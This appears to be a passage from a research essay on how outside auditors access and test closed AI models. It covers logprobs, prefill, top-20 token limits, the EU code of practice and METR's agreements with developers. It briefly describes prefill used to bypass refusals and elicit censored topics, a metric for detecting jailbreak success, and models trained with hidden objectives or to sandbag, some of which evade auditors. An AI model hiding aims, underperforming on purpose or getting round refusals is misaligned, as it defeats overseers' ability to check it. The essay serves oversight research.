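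The benchmark compares tools rather than levels of access, since anyone with the weights can also use prefill and plain continuation. Its results therefore don't show that auditors can do without weights. Its "black-box" category also covers more access than most customers get, and only the first row of the table matches an ordinary chat interface. The three best results all depend on control over the text being continued, which the newest closed models don't allow.

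Plain continuation did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, where it succeeded 83% to 87% of the time. A model that continues raw text can produce passages resembling the documents it trained on, so this method may work partly by giving an auditor indirect access to the training data. It helped much less on models that had learned from conversations. On those with the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

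Researchers deliberately gave all these models their secrets in one short round of training, and secrets that develop during ordinary training may be harder to find. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) avoids this problem by using models whose own developers trained them to withhold information. One of its methods turns a question about the treatment of Falun Gong detainees into the first half of a sentence for the model to complete. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) cites earlier work in which prefill got DeepSeek R1 to discuss political topics it had been trained to avoid. Prefill can therefore work outside artificial tests, though censored information is easier to uncover than a hidden aim because the auditor already knows what to ask about.

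### What auditors lose with a top-20 list

For yes/no questions, a top-20 list is almost as good as the full distribution. It can fail completely when a test depends on less likely tokens, as a 2026 study of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) found. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, compared two groups of tokens at each step of a reply. One group, including "Sure" and "Step", suggests that the model is complying, and the other, including "Sorry" and "illegal", suggests a refusal. With c(t) and r(t) as the average logits of the highest-scoring tokens in each group at step t, the margin is

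S(t) = c(t) − r(t)

If the averages are 3 and 5, the margin is −2 and the model is leaning towards refusal. Logprobs would give the same margin.

The method shows when a model complies with a jailbreak. In some successful jailbreaks, signs of refusal appear too late to prevent compliance, and in others they hardly appear. The margin, averaged over the first five tokens, separated successful jailbreaks from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.77.

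Park and colleagues then simulated an ordinary API by keeping only the top 20 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B, which left about 2% to 3% of the relevant tokens. The correlation between the shortened and full versions of the margin fell to between −0.12 and −0.01. The two versions agreed on whether the model was leaning towards refusal only 52% to 58% of the time, little better than chance. Even with 200 tokens, the correlation was 0.04 for one type of jailbreak and 0.47 for another. A test that assigned the missing tokens an upper limit might do somewhat better, but it would still lack measurements for most of the relevant tokens.

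An API could fix this by letting the auditor choose which tokens' log-probabilities it returns. For Llama 3.1, the test uses 103 of the 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary. But someone could also use this feature to collect a full distribution in about 1,250 requests and, with enough distributions, work out the model's width. Providers can therefore offer it more easily to known auditors than to all customers.

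The audit of AI agents by Liao and colleagues lost more, because no closed model they tried would score a fixed action such as emailing a contract to Alice. Their substitute was to ask GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini whether the context supported the action, and to calculate

ln P(yes) − ln P(no)

They then removed the information the agent should have ignored and measured how much this number changed, both in cases where such information had strongly affected open-weight models and in cases where it had not.

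| Model | Average change, weakly affected cases | Average change, strongly affected cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2.98 | 3.69 |
| GPT-4o | 1.45 | 1.41 |

The two groups look alike for GPT-4o, either because the yes/no question is a poor substitute for scoring the action or because the cases that affect GPT-4o differ from those that affect the open models. An auditor with scoring access could tell which. Without it, the GPT-4o result is not evidence for or against a problem.

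### Access by agreement

An auditor who needs more access than the public interface provides has to get it from the developer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes three levels of access and matches them to terms in the EU's code.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Suggested use | Term in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
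| AL1 | Black-box, sometimes with reasoning text | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models | Best practice |
| AL2 | Grey-box, for example with logprobs | Substantial | Releases with a significant jump in ability | State of the art |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the results | More innovative |

The proposal treats time as a separate kind of access. The longest assessments it describes take more than 20 working days, but UK AISI and another evaluator, Apollo Research, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In the sandbagging game, the auditors had permission to run the fine-tuning test that would probably have caught Oak, but they ran out of time.

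The EU code itself is less specific. Its definition of "appropriate" measures covers those "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk, but doesn't mention logits, reasoning text or fine-tuning. The code's glossary does list reasoning traces among the things that can help show an evaluation is sound. AEF-1, a separate standard for outside evaluations, calls for "sufficient technical access" to assess the characteristics in question. Under either wording, a developer and an auditor could reasonably disagree about whether a top-20 list is enough.

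Companies that sign the code must have independent outsiders evaluate their models. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two exemptions, for a model that is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, and for a company that can't find a qualified evaluator. Evaluators count as independent if they don't depend on the company financially or operationally and the company doesn't control their conclusions. The European Commission's own powers include access to models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission could begin enforcing them.

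The deepest known access has come through voluntary agreements, many of them with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought that customers can't see. Anthropic went further in October 2026, when *An update on independent evaluators* announced employee-like access for six METR staff and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own scope.

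| Arrangement | Access | Who can remove material before publication |
|---|---|---|
| EU code (2025) | "Appropriate" | The company, from the summaries it publishes |
| METR's study of four companies (early 2026) | Most capable internal models, with raw reasoning | The companies, with a statement by METR on whether the removals mattered |
| METR at Anthropic (October 2026) | Employee-like, for six people | Anthropic, within narrow limits and without a veto |
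| OpenAI's embedded assessors (November 2026) | An agreed scope for each | OpenAI, for confidential information; it can also ask for delays |

The access levels are the most explicit about logprobs, reasoning text and fine-tuning. Of these, METR's study mentions only the reasoning text. "Employee-like" access could include all three, but permissions vary among an AI company's employees, so the phrase leaves unclear whether METR can fine-tune a model or run its own code on the weights.

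The right to redact matters because readers can't repeat the auditor's work. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it saw five passages left out of the public version and a draft of an internal review, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR tried to indicate where its conclusions depend on nonpublic evidence, which helps readers see how much they are taking on trust. It also promised a further review if changes to Anthropic's public version affected its opinions.

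Even narrow redactions can remove the evidence readers most want to see. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers could see METR's conclusion but couldn't check the main reasons for it.

### Researchers without an agreement

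Most researchers have only the public interfaces. On the newest closed models in late 2026, they could collect replies, vary the prompts and read summaries of the reasoning. With this access, an auditor can prove that a failure exists, compare how a model treats two groups of people on a set of test cases, and estimate how often a behavior follows a given prompt. Researchers could do more where an interface still offered logprobs or prefill.

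They could not test whether the hidden reasoning drives the answers. Their evidence about hidden aims came from the model's behaviour and its statements about itself. A negative result at this level is weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. In the *AuditBench* comparison, an agent with ordinary chat access missed the hidden behaviour in almost two thirds of its investigations, although every model had one.

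Open-weight models allow every test, and a method that fails on them is unlikely to work on a closed model with less access. But findings about a particular open model don't necessarily apply to closed ones, as the GPT-4o result shows. Researchers can repeat work on a closed model only while the provider keeps that model available and unchanged.

### Is wider access too dangerous?

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* lists several substantial security objections to wider access. Logprobs can reveal a model's architecture. A version without safeguards could help a malicious evaluator carry out a cyberattack. Evaluators who learn where a company's safety filters are weak could leak that information, and those who work with several companies could carry ideas from one to another. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time and can delay a release.

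Casper and colleagues argue that companies can reduce the risk of leaks to a level comparable with that of everyday practices. An auditor's program can run on the developer's servers and use the weights without copying them. Auditors can also work in a secure room at the company, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Contracts can require confidentiality, as in financial audits, and AI companies already trust their employees with the same secrets, although employees may move to a competitor. The technical safeguards are unfinished because someone still has to decide which requests are safe. Some harmless-looking outputs, such as the products of weights and activations, might let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

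The danger depends heavily on the type of access. Stolen weights would give away the whole model, so there is a strong case for keeping them on the developer's servers. Logprobs mainly reveal the model's size, which does little harm. Raw reasoning and prefill are both risky to offer to everyone, because competitors want raw reasoning for distillation and prefill can bypass refusals.

A provider can't distinguish auditors from people copying its model by limiting volume. A full resampling study of one long reasoning trace takes about 30 million tokens. About 500 such studies would use as much text as the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic accused three companies of collecting, if those exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each. The auditor's text would be much less useful for training because it would cover the same few hundred problems repeatedly, but the provider would have to know who was asking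 and why to tell the two apart.

Security concerns are therefore a better reason to check auditors' identities and supervise their work than to refuse them access. If developers offered logprobs, raw reasoning and prefill on their own servers, auditors could run most of the tests in this field without being given the weights. This would not replace access to training data, which may have mattered more than the weights in the hidden-objectives game.

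Under the voluntary agreements, the company being audited also decides who gets access. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, even if it is completely free to publish. Publishing the criteria for access and having an outside body settle disputes over redactions would reduce that pressure without putting more of the model at risk.
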